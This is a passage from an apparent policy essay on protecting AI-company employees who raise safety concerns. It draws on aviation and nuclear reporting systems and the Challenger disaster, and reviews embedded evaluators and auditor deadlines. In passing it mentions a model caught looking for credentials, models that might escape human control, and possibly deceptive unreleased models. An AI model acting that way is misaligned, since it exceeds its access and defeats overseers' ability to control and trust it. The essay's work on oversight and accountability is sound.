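The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. So in 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and had a good technical reputation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports, and works like this:

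1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an incident to NASA and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached, so the promise of confidentiality doesn't extend to those.
3. The analysts may telephone the reporter to ask what happened.
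4. NASA date-stamps the strip, sends it back to the reporter as proof of filing and removes identifying details from the report.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also adds reports to a public database that anyone can search.

Reports to NASA are confidential rather than anonymous. NASA knows who the reporter is for a short time, so it can ask follow-up questions.

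The FAA adds a limited form of immunity. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA. The FAA may not use her report against her, but it may learn of the error from radar and record a violation. She can then avoid a fine or suspension by showing the stamped strip from her report, if she filed within ten days and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and not shown that she was unfit to fly.

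These conditions address the complaint that immunity protects wrongdoers. The pilot gives up very little by reporting an honest mistake, and she gets no immunity for a deliberate one. But the immunity binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop her airline from disciplining her if the airline learns of the error another way.

No one has run a controlled test of how many accidents NASA's aviation safety reporting system has prevented. Researchers also can't use the number of reports to estimate how often an error occurs, because people choose whether to file and have a reason to do so when they fear a penalty. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it relies on the FAA and the airlines to act on the information it sends them.

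### How the nuclear regulator looks for fear

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes reports of safety concerns and also checks whether people at nuclear plants are willing to make them. In 1996 it issued a policy statement on a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation.

The statement followed a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where an engineer, George Galatis, had objected to the way the plant moved hot fuel during refuelling. Dyck and colleagues include his employer, Northeast Utilities, in their fraud study as an example of how an employee can come across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent organisation to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns.

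A worker at a US nuclear plant can take a concern to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector stationed at the site or to a hotline. An NRC panel decides whether the agency will inspect the problem itself or ask the plant's owner to investigate, without naming the worker. The NRC later tells the worker what it found. If the employer retaliates, the Labor Department can order it to reinstate and compensate the worker, and the NRC can separately penalise it for breaking the agency's rule against retaliation.

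Inspectors also interview staff during routine inspections and ask whether they would hesitate to raise a concern. If the answers are bad enough, the NRC can send the plant's owner a formal letter requiring it to explain how it will fix the problem. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in March 2016, after concluding that some control-room operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns. The NRC did not need to prove that the company had punished a particular operator, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

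The policy statement isn't a binding rule, though the ban on retaliation is. Interviews also have a weakness, since people who are afraid of their managers may be afraid to tell an inspector so. The Watts Bar letter came 20 years after the policy statement, so the policy had not stopped a plant from developing the same kind of problem.

### Challenger: a warning that changed nothing

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints and let hot gas escape. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned the company in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

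The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers on the conference call attacked the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the advice over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

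The engineers had warned the right people clearly and in time, so a ban on retaliation wouldn't have changed the decision that night. Their warning stopped with people who had a reason to keep to the schedule. The presidential commission found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch had not heard about Thiokol's original recommendation against launching.

The engineers also had trouble proving their case. They focused on flights with damaged O-rings, including one at 75°F, which made temperature seem to matter less than it did. The commission later compared all the flights and found O-ring damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. This comparison was strong evidence, but nobody had presented it on the call. NASA's managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was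 safe.

OpenAI's executives gave a similar answer when they were warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. In both cases, the people who heard the warning were also responsible for the timetable.

### Two statistics that people often misread

The figure of more than 90% that AIWI cites, and credits to research by Kohn and others, is the share of corporate retaliation cases that involve people who reported internally. It could be that high even if going to a regulator were twice as dangerous, as in this invented example:

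| | Tell the company first | Go straight to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report | 950 | 50 |
| Chance of retaliation | 20% | 40% |
| Retaliation cases | 190 | 20 |

Internal reporters make up 190 of the 210 cases, or just over 90%. To compare the risks, you would need to know how many people took each route and suffered no retaliation, but those people don't appear in court records. The records also leave out anyone who suffered retaliation but could not afford to sue or didn't know they could.

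The same objection applies to the most alarming figure in the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues. They reported that 82% of the employees they could name said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Dey and colleagues note that this figure is based on 17 people. All 17 had exposed a major fraud at a large company, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens to someone who reports a skipped test.

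The second statistic, from the SEC, is that about three-quarters of the people who won its awards had first raised the problem inside their company. Campaigners for better internal channels cite this as evidence that employees try them first. That is true of award winners, but the statistic doesn't show whether the channels work, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has no reason to go to the SEC. If 30 of 40 award winners had told their company first, the share would be 75% whether companies had fixed all but 30 of 10,000 problems reported internally or only 30 of 60.

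Award winners are also a tiny and unusual group. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports that the SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and issued final orders denying awards to 275 people. Comparing the year's 48 winners with its 27,000 tips shows how highly selected the group behind the three-quarters figure is, though the ratio isn't a true success rate because most winners sent their tips years earlier.

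By contrast, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only half of those who sued under the False Claims Act had reported internally first, and that internal reporting was less likely when the company had weak governance. Their sample includes failed lawsuits, while the SEC's includes only successful tips. Applying either percentage to AI employees would be unwise because they may have no illegal act to report.

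### What carries over to AI

People report more when they would lose less by being dismissed. This is the finding most likely to hold for AI companies, because it came from many ordinary employers and doesn't depend on the industry. But the effect may not be the same size at AI companies. Unemployment benefits replace part of an ordinary wage for some months, whereas an AI researcher may lose millions of dollars in shares, or a visa.

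Cash rewards would be harder to transfer, because they are a share of money that someone recovers. The government can recover an overcharge, but there may be nothing to recover when a company runs a dangerous test and nothing goes wrong. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. A reward of 10% to 30% of the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than the roughly $2 million in OpenAI shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked for the right to criticise the company. Under the SEC's rule, a single $1 million fine would not earn a reward, because the penalties must exceed that amount.

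All these systems also work best when people agree on what counts as a violation. A pilot knows her assigned altitude, and a hospital accountant can usually recognise a false invoice. But two competent AI researchers can disagree about whether a safety test was adequate, so if AI employees had immunity only for reporting "violations", many wouldn't know whether their concerns qualified. The nuclear approach suits AI better in this respect, since the NRC accepts concerns about safety and asks whether people feel free to raise them.

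The small number of AI employers makes confidentiality harder. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands by removing her name, the date and the flight number. Removing such details would do much less to hide one of the few people who ran a particular AI test. A small industry also limits where a dismissed employee can go. Of the whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues could trace, 42% ended up in a different industry. A billing clerk can take her skills to a new industry more easily than someone who has spent ten years learning to train frontier models.

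Some of the harms AI employees fear have never happened, so they can't point to a record of them. Thiokol's engineers had 24 earlier flights to learn from and still lost the argument. An employee who thinks the next model could escape human control may have only a few odd test results. Near misses can help, as they do in aviation, and the AI breaches of 2026 have provided some. But near misses in aviation closely resemble accidents, while it's much less certain that a model caught looking for credentials resembles one that could cause a catastrophe.

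The biggest difference may be that AI has no mature regulator. NASA's promise of confidentiality is valuable to pilots partly because the FAA can take away their licences. AI researchers don't need a licence, and they fear punishment from their employer, which immunity like the FAA's wouldn't prevent. NASA and the NRC can also pass a report to someone with the power to ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. Heese and Leonelli (2025) observe in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that even in established industries, employees hold back because they don't know that a regulator's reporting programme exists or aren't sure that it will investigate. An AI employee in California has more reason to hesitate, because the official who receives her report may have no power to stop a test that is dangerous but legal.

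## Which safeguards for employee speech could outsiders check?

A company risks little by promising not to retaliate, because outsiders can rarely tell whether it has kept the promise. Suppose half of AI companies would punish an employee who criticized them and half would not. If 90% of the punitive companies and 95% of the tolerant ones publish the same promise, reading it should raise an outsider's estimate that a company is tolerant from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose 80% of the tolerant companies but only 20% of the punitive ones would let an outside body survey their staff and publish the results. If a company agreed to the survey, the estimate should rise from 50% to 80%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why outsiders should look for safeguards that a company planning to punish critics would be reluctant to accept.

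*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang and dozens of colleagues, brought this way of thinking into the AI debate. They argued that ethical principles were not enough and that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for outsiders to weigh the evidence for and against them. They proposed third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems, and shared records of incidents, among other measures. Wang worked on the report as an OpenAI intern in 2019, according to Korbak and colleagues. The report mostly concerned AI systems, but a company can also make verifiable claims about how it treats its staff.

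### Contracts and shares

A company that says it won't enforce its non-disparagement agreements could put that promise in a contract. The contract would release all current and former staff from any term that forbids criticism, and give each of them the right to enforce the release in court. Outsiders could read the contract, and former employees could compare it with what they had signed. An announcement alone is a weaker safeguard. Sarah Wynn-Williams's lawyers cite Meta's public commitments not to enforce such agreements, yet Meta has enforced one against her.

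A company could get around the waiver by exempting settlements, which it would most likely offer to people who already have a grievance. It could also keep the waiver and interpret its confidentiality terms very broadly. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses that required staff to stay silent and let the company take back their stock options. But OpenAI still uses mutual non-disparagement clauses in some cases, and Anthropic's promise covers only safety concerns. Neither company appears to have published a release that every former employee could clearly enforce.

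The company would protect vested equity in a similar way, by writing into its share plan that it cannot cancel someone's shares, buy them back cheaply or block their sale because of what that person said. Listed companies generally have to file their share plans with the SEC, so outsiders can check Anthropic's more easily now that it is public.

The main loophole at a private company is its control over share sales, so outsiders would also need to know how many former employees it had barred from selling and why. The protection also wouldn't cover unvested shares, such as those Jacob Coxon gave up. A company could dismiss someone two months before her shares vested without taking any she already owned. No frontier AI company appears to publish figures on which former employees may sell.

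### Someone independent to tell

An independent recipient is a person or organisation outside the company who receives employees' reports and can take them to the board without an executive's permission. Outsiders would want to know who appoints the recipient, who pays them and who can dismiss them. The recipient could publish a short annual statement of how many concerns they took to the board and whether the directors replied.

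A company could weaken this safeguard by appointing its own law firm. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers have to act in the company's interest and don't have to pass complaints to the government. A company could also appoint someone independent but give them too little money to investigate.

No frontier AI company appears to have such a recipient for its staff, but OpenAI has given some outside evaluators a similar route to its board. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its upcoming work inside the company in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. OpenAI could open the same route to its employees without revealing any secrets.

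An employee who isn't sure she has anything to report first needs advice on whether she does. AIWI's Third Opinion service offers such advice anonymously and lets her help choose the experts. Suppose the tester at Calder, the imaginary company, wants to know whether dropping test questions after two bad runs is normal. She could ask about the practice without naming Calder or describing the questions. The expert could tell her whether the practice was suspicious, but not whether dropping these particular questions was justified.

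Outsiders can check that the service exists, but confidentiality makes it hard to check how well it works. A company could also undermine the service by treating any question to an outsider as a leak. It could prevent this by stating in its policy that using such a service is not misconduct, but no company is known to have done so.

### How to read a count of reports

AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, what they did in response, how many of the people who made them complained of retaliation, and what share of those people later left. It also wants companies to publish the share of reports made anonymously, the rate of appeals, and evidence that staff know about and trust the system. No frontier AI company regularly publishes these figures. Backers of AIWI's campaign include Transparency International and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, according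 to WIN, an international network of whistleblowing organisations (WIN, 2025).

The number of reports is hard to interpret without the other figures. Suppose companies A and B have 2,000 employees each, and employees report 40 concerns a year at A and none at B. B may be safer, its staff may be too frightened to report anything, or they may not know that the channel exists. B's own records can't show which explanation is right, because without reports there are no outcomes or appeals to examine, and no reporters to check for retaliation. Finding out would require asking the staff or having someone else investigate.

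| Extra figure | If B is safer | If B's staff are frightened | If B's staff don't know about the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who saw a serious problem in the past year | Very few | Many | Many |
| Employees who know how to report one | Most | Most | Very few |
| Employees who expect reporting to harm them | Few | Most | Few |
| Problems that evaluators find and staff already knew about | Very few | Many | Many |

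Suppose half the people at A who see a serious problem report it. If only two people at B saw one and were equally willing to report it, there would be a one in four chance that neither did, so B's zero reports would need no special explanation. If 80 people saw one, zero reports would be as unlikely as 80 coin tosses all landing tails. Something would have to be stopping people from reporting, and the second and third rows of the table would help show whether it was ignorance or fear.

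A's figure is also hard to interpret, because 40 reports could describe 40 different problems or one problem that 40 people noticed. Suppose 40 different people made the reports and six of them left within a year, when 10% of all A's staff left. You would expect four departures, but chance alone would produce at least six about one time in five, so six would be weak evidence of retaliation. Several years of figures would be more useful than one.

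A company could keep its published count of employee reports low by relabelling them. For example, if OpenAI counted only formal investigations, it would leave out everything it handles as an AI safety concern. A company could also raise the count by encouraging trivial reports once outsiders began to treat a high number as a good sign. An auditor could limit both tricks by comparing the published figures with the reporting platform's log and reading a sample of the cases.

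### Surveys that the company does not run

In a credible staff survey, an outside body would write the questions, invite every employee and contractor, keep the raw answers and publish the results whatever they were. It could ask whether people had seen a serious problem, had told anyone about it and would hesitate to do so again. Outsiders could check the questionnaire, the response rate and how the answers changed from year to year.

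The response rate matters because frightened people may be the least likely to answer. Suppose 400 of B's 2,000 employees reply and 40 of them are afraid to report a concern. That is 10% of those who answered, but the true share could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the others are afraid, to 82%, if all of them are. If 1,800 people reply and 180 are afraid, the true share must be between 9% and 19%.

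A company could undermine the survey by demanding a veto over publication, leaving out contractors or letting managers hint at the answers they want. It could also ask for results by team, which might reveal who said what in a team of five, so the outside body should combine results from small teams before anyone at the company sees them. No frontier AI company is known to have adopted a survey like this. AIWI has surveyed AI staff, but without a company's full staff list, it can't invite everyone or calculate a reliable response rate.

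### Altman's promise of access for evaluators

Companies have moved faster on access for evaluators than on any of these safeguards. On 9 September 2026, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour. Three days later, Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", according to Koch and his co-authors. Mowshowitz describes this as a pledge to match one Anthropic had made.

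The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what such access would have to include. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Brundage, signed it on 18 September. OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms that Apollo and Transluce have described meet some of the forum's conditions and fall well short of others.

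| | What the forum asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees have | Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and OpenAI decides whether it gets more |
| Talking to staff | Candid, direct, one-on-one conversations | Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive talk with an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved |
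| Publication | Time-limited redactions, only to protect critical interests | Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, and OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information |
| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee directly |

The publication rule matters because employees' most alarming claims in November were about unreleased models. Transluce could find that one of those models was deceptive and tell the board's committee, but not the public.

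Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The current access isn't what Altman promised, though a cautious start is reasonable for a company that has to protect its models, and Transluce expects broader access in 2027.

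The organisations also differ in independence. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. By contrast, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

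By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope of Apollo's work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described six evaluators working inside OpenAI for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

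Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the agreement. But Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so it can at least argue its case. An OpenAI employee who thought the company had narrowed a safety test too much would have no comparable right.

### Written rules for talking to evaluators

Employees need to know what they may tell an evaluator. Koch and his co-authors report that, according to Balesni, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Employees can't follow a limit of "too much" because it doesn't specify what they may say.

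A clear rule would name the off-limits subjects, such as a model's design or customers' data, list the approved messaging apps, and allow everything else. The company would date each version and give the evaluator a copy, so it could not quietly change the rule after a dispute. Outsiders could read the rule and ask the evaluator whether the company had followed it. But a company could make the rule meaningless with a broad exception for "sensitive information", or approve requests so slowly that the evaluator ran out of time.

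Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's safeguards, because Apollo has published some of the terms that bind its own team. Mowshowitz quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule is a sensible protection against gossip, and a refusal would itself be informative. But an employee whose remark prompted the request for confirmation might be easy to identify.

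### What evaluators and employees can do for each other

Employees can tell evaluators where to look. Suppose Calder has records of 200 test runs, three of which would reveal a problem, and an evaluator has time to examine 20. If she picks them at random, she has about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three. If the tester tells her which runs to ask for, she can find all three. Von Arx told NPR that staff, when interviewed, "tell you what you're missing."

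This help is especially valuable when the problem lies outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An evaluator who tests only the finished model will miss these risks, but the people who run the monitors may know about them.

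Evaluators can in turn confirm what employees say, for example by rerunning Calder's missing questions. They can also protect the tester by routinely asking every team for all its test runs, so that a request for these three doesn't reveal a tip-off. If the evaluator must alert Calder whenever an unapproved employee contacts her, the tester loses that protection and may decide not to contact her.

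To confirm a claim, the evaluator has to examine the evidence herself rather than repeat what the tester told her. She may also keep quiet for some of the same reasons as an employee, because a company can decline to invite her back. The forum therefore wants companies to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and it wants funding that continues after an unflattering report.

### The auditors due by 31 December

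The White House has set a deadline for a related outside check, the hiring of external auditors. In late September, AI companies signed an accord with four voluntary commitments, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that on 3 December the White House published dates that the administration's AI task force had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

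Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". In January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but perhaps not what the auditor is allowed to see. No date has been set for finishing the audits. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow audit on December 31. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so the company may argue that it has already complied.

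None of the dated commitments covers employees who raise concerns. But an auditor with enough access could check most of the safeguards discussed here, for example by comparing a company's standard contracts with its public promises.

### Reviewing the dismissals of safety staff

A company could also agree to an independent review whenever it dismisses a member of its safety staff. Someone the executives did not choose would read the file, decide whether the evidence supported the stated reason, and compare the case with how the company had treated other employees. If the company feared a leak, it could cut off the dismissed employee's access immediately but keep paying them until the review ended.

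Outsiders could check the reviewer's terms, how many dismissals the reviewer had examined and how often the reviewer disagreed with the company, but they would have to trust the reviewer about the confidential details. The company could most easily evade the review by pressing someone to resign or making their job redundant instead of formally dismissing them, or by moving them off the safety team first. The agreement should therefore cover every departure by someone who had recently raised a concern, including people outside the safety team.

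No frontier AI company appears to have adopted this safeguard. But OpenAI had a law firm examine the board's 2023 removal of Altman, and published a summary. It could commission a similar review for a researcher.

### A government office that understands the report

A government office that receives employees' reports would need engineers and scientists as well as lawyers. If Calder's tester tells an ordinary prosecutor that managers dropped the best questions, the prosecutor may not know whether she is right. A biologist with secure access to the questions and the model could rerun the test and find out. The office would also need a secure way to store the tester's evidence and the power to demand Calder's records.

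Outsiders could check the government office's budget, how many technical staff it employs, how quickly it responds and how many reports lead to an inspection. The SEC already publishes annual figures on its tips and awards. A company can't abolish the office, but it could give fewer employees access to test results or warn staff that technical evidence is a trade secret.

Channels for reporting concerns outside the company depend mainly on governments. The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general already accept reports. Companies could help by stating in their contracts that staff may take evidence to a named technical institute, even one without enforcement powers. No company is known to have published such a term.

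### Whether regulation should come first

Some campaigners think binding rules matter more than any of these safeguards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations called for mandatory government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They listed whistleblower protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", but did not include them in the minimum they would accept.

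The argument for this order is strong. Employee speech depends on someone noticing a problem and risking a career to report it, and even then nobody may have the power to act. A legal standard would apply to every company, whether or not its employees were willing to take that risk. It would also make employee speech more effective, because someone who reported a breach would have a rule to cite and an authority that could enforce it. Companies that adopted voluntary safeguards, meanwhile, could use them to argue that Congress should wait.

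But regulators depend on insiders too. The SEC has lawyers, accountants and the power to demand documents, and it still pays people for tips. The signatories cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as one reason for the Senate to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares to keep his freedom to speak, was a signatory. Alex Turner, who wrote the Fortune article with Koch, also signed, so people can campaign for binding rules and support whistleblowers at the same time.

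Employee speech is a weak substitute for regulation, as critics say, but it can make regulation work better. A law could require Calder to report every test run. If Calder reported only the third of three runs, an inspector might find the other two in its records, but she would be much more likely to look for them if the tester had told her they existed.
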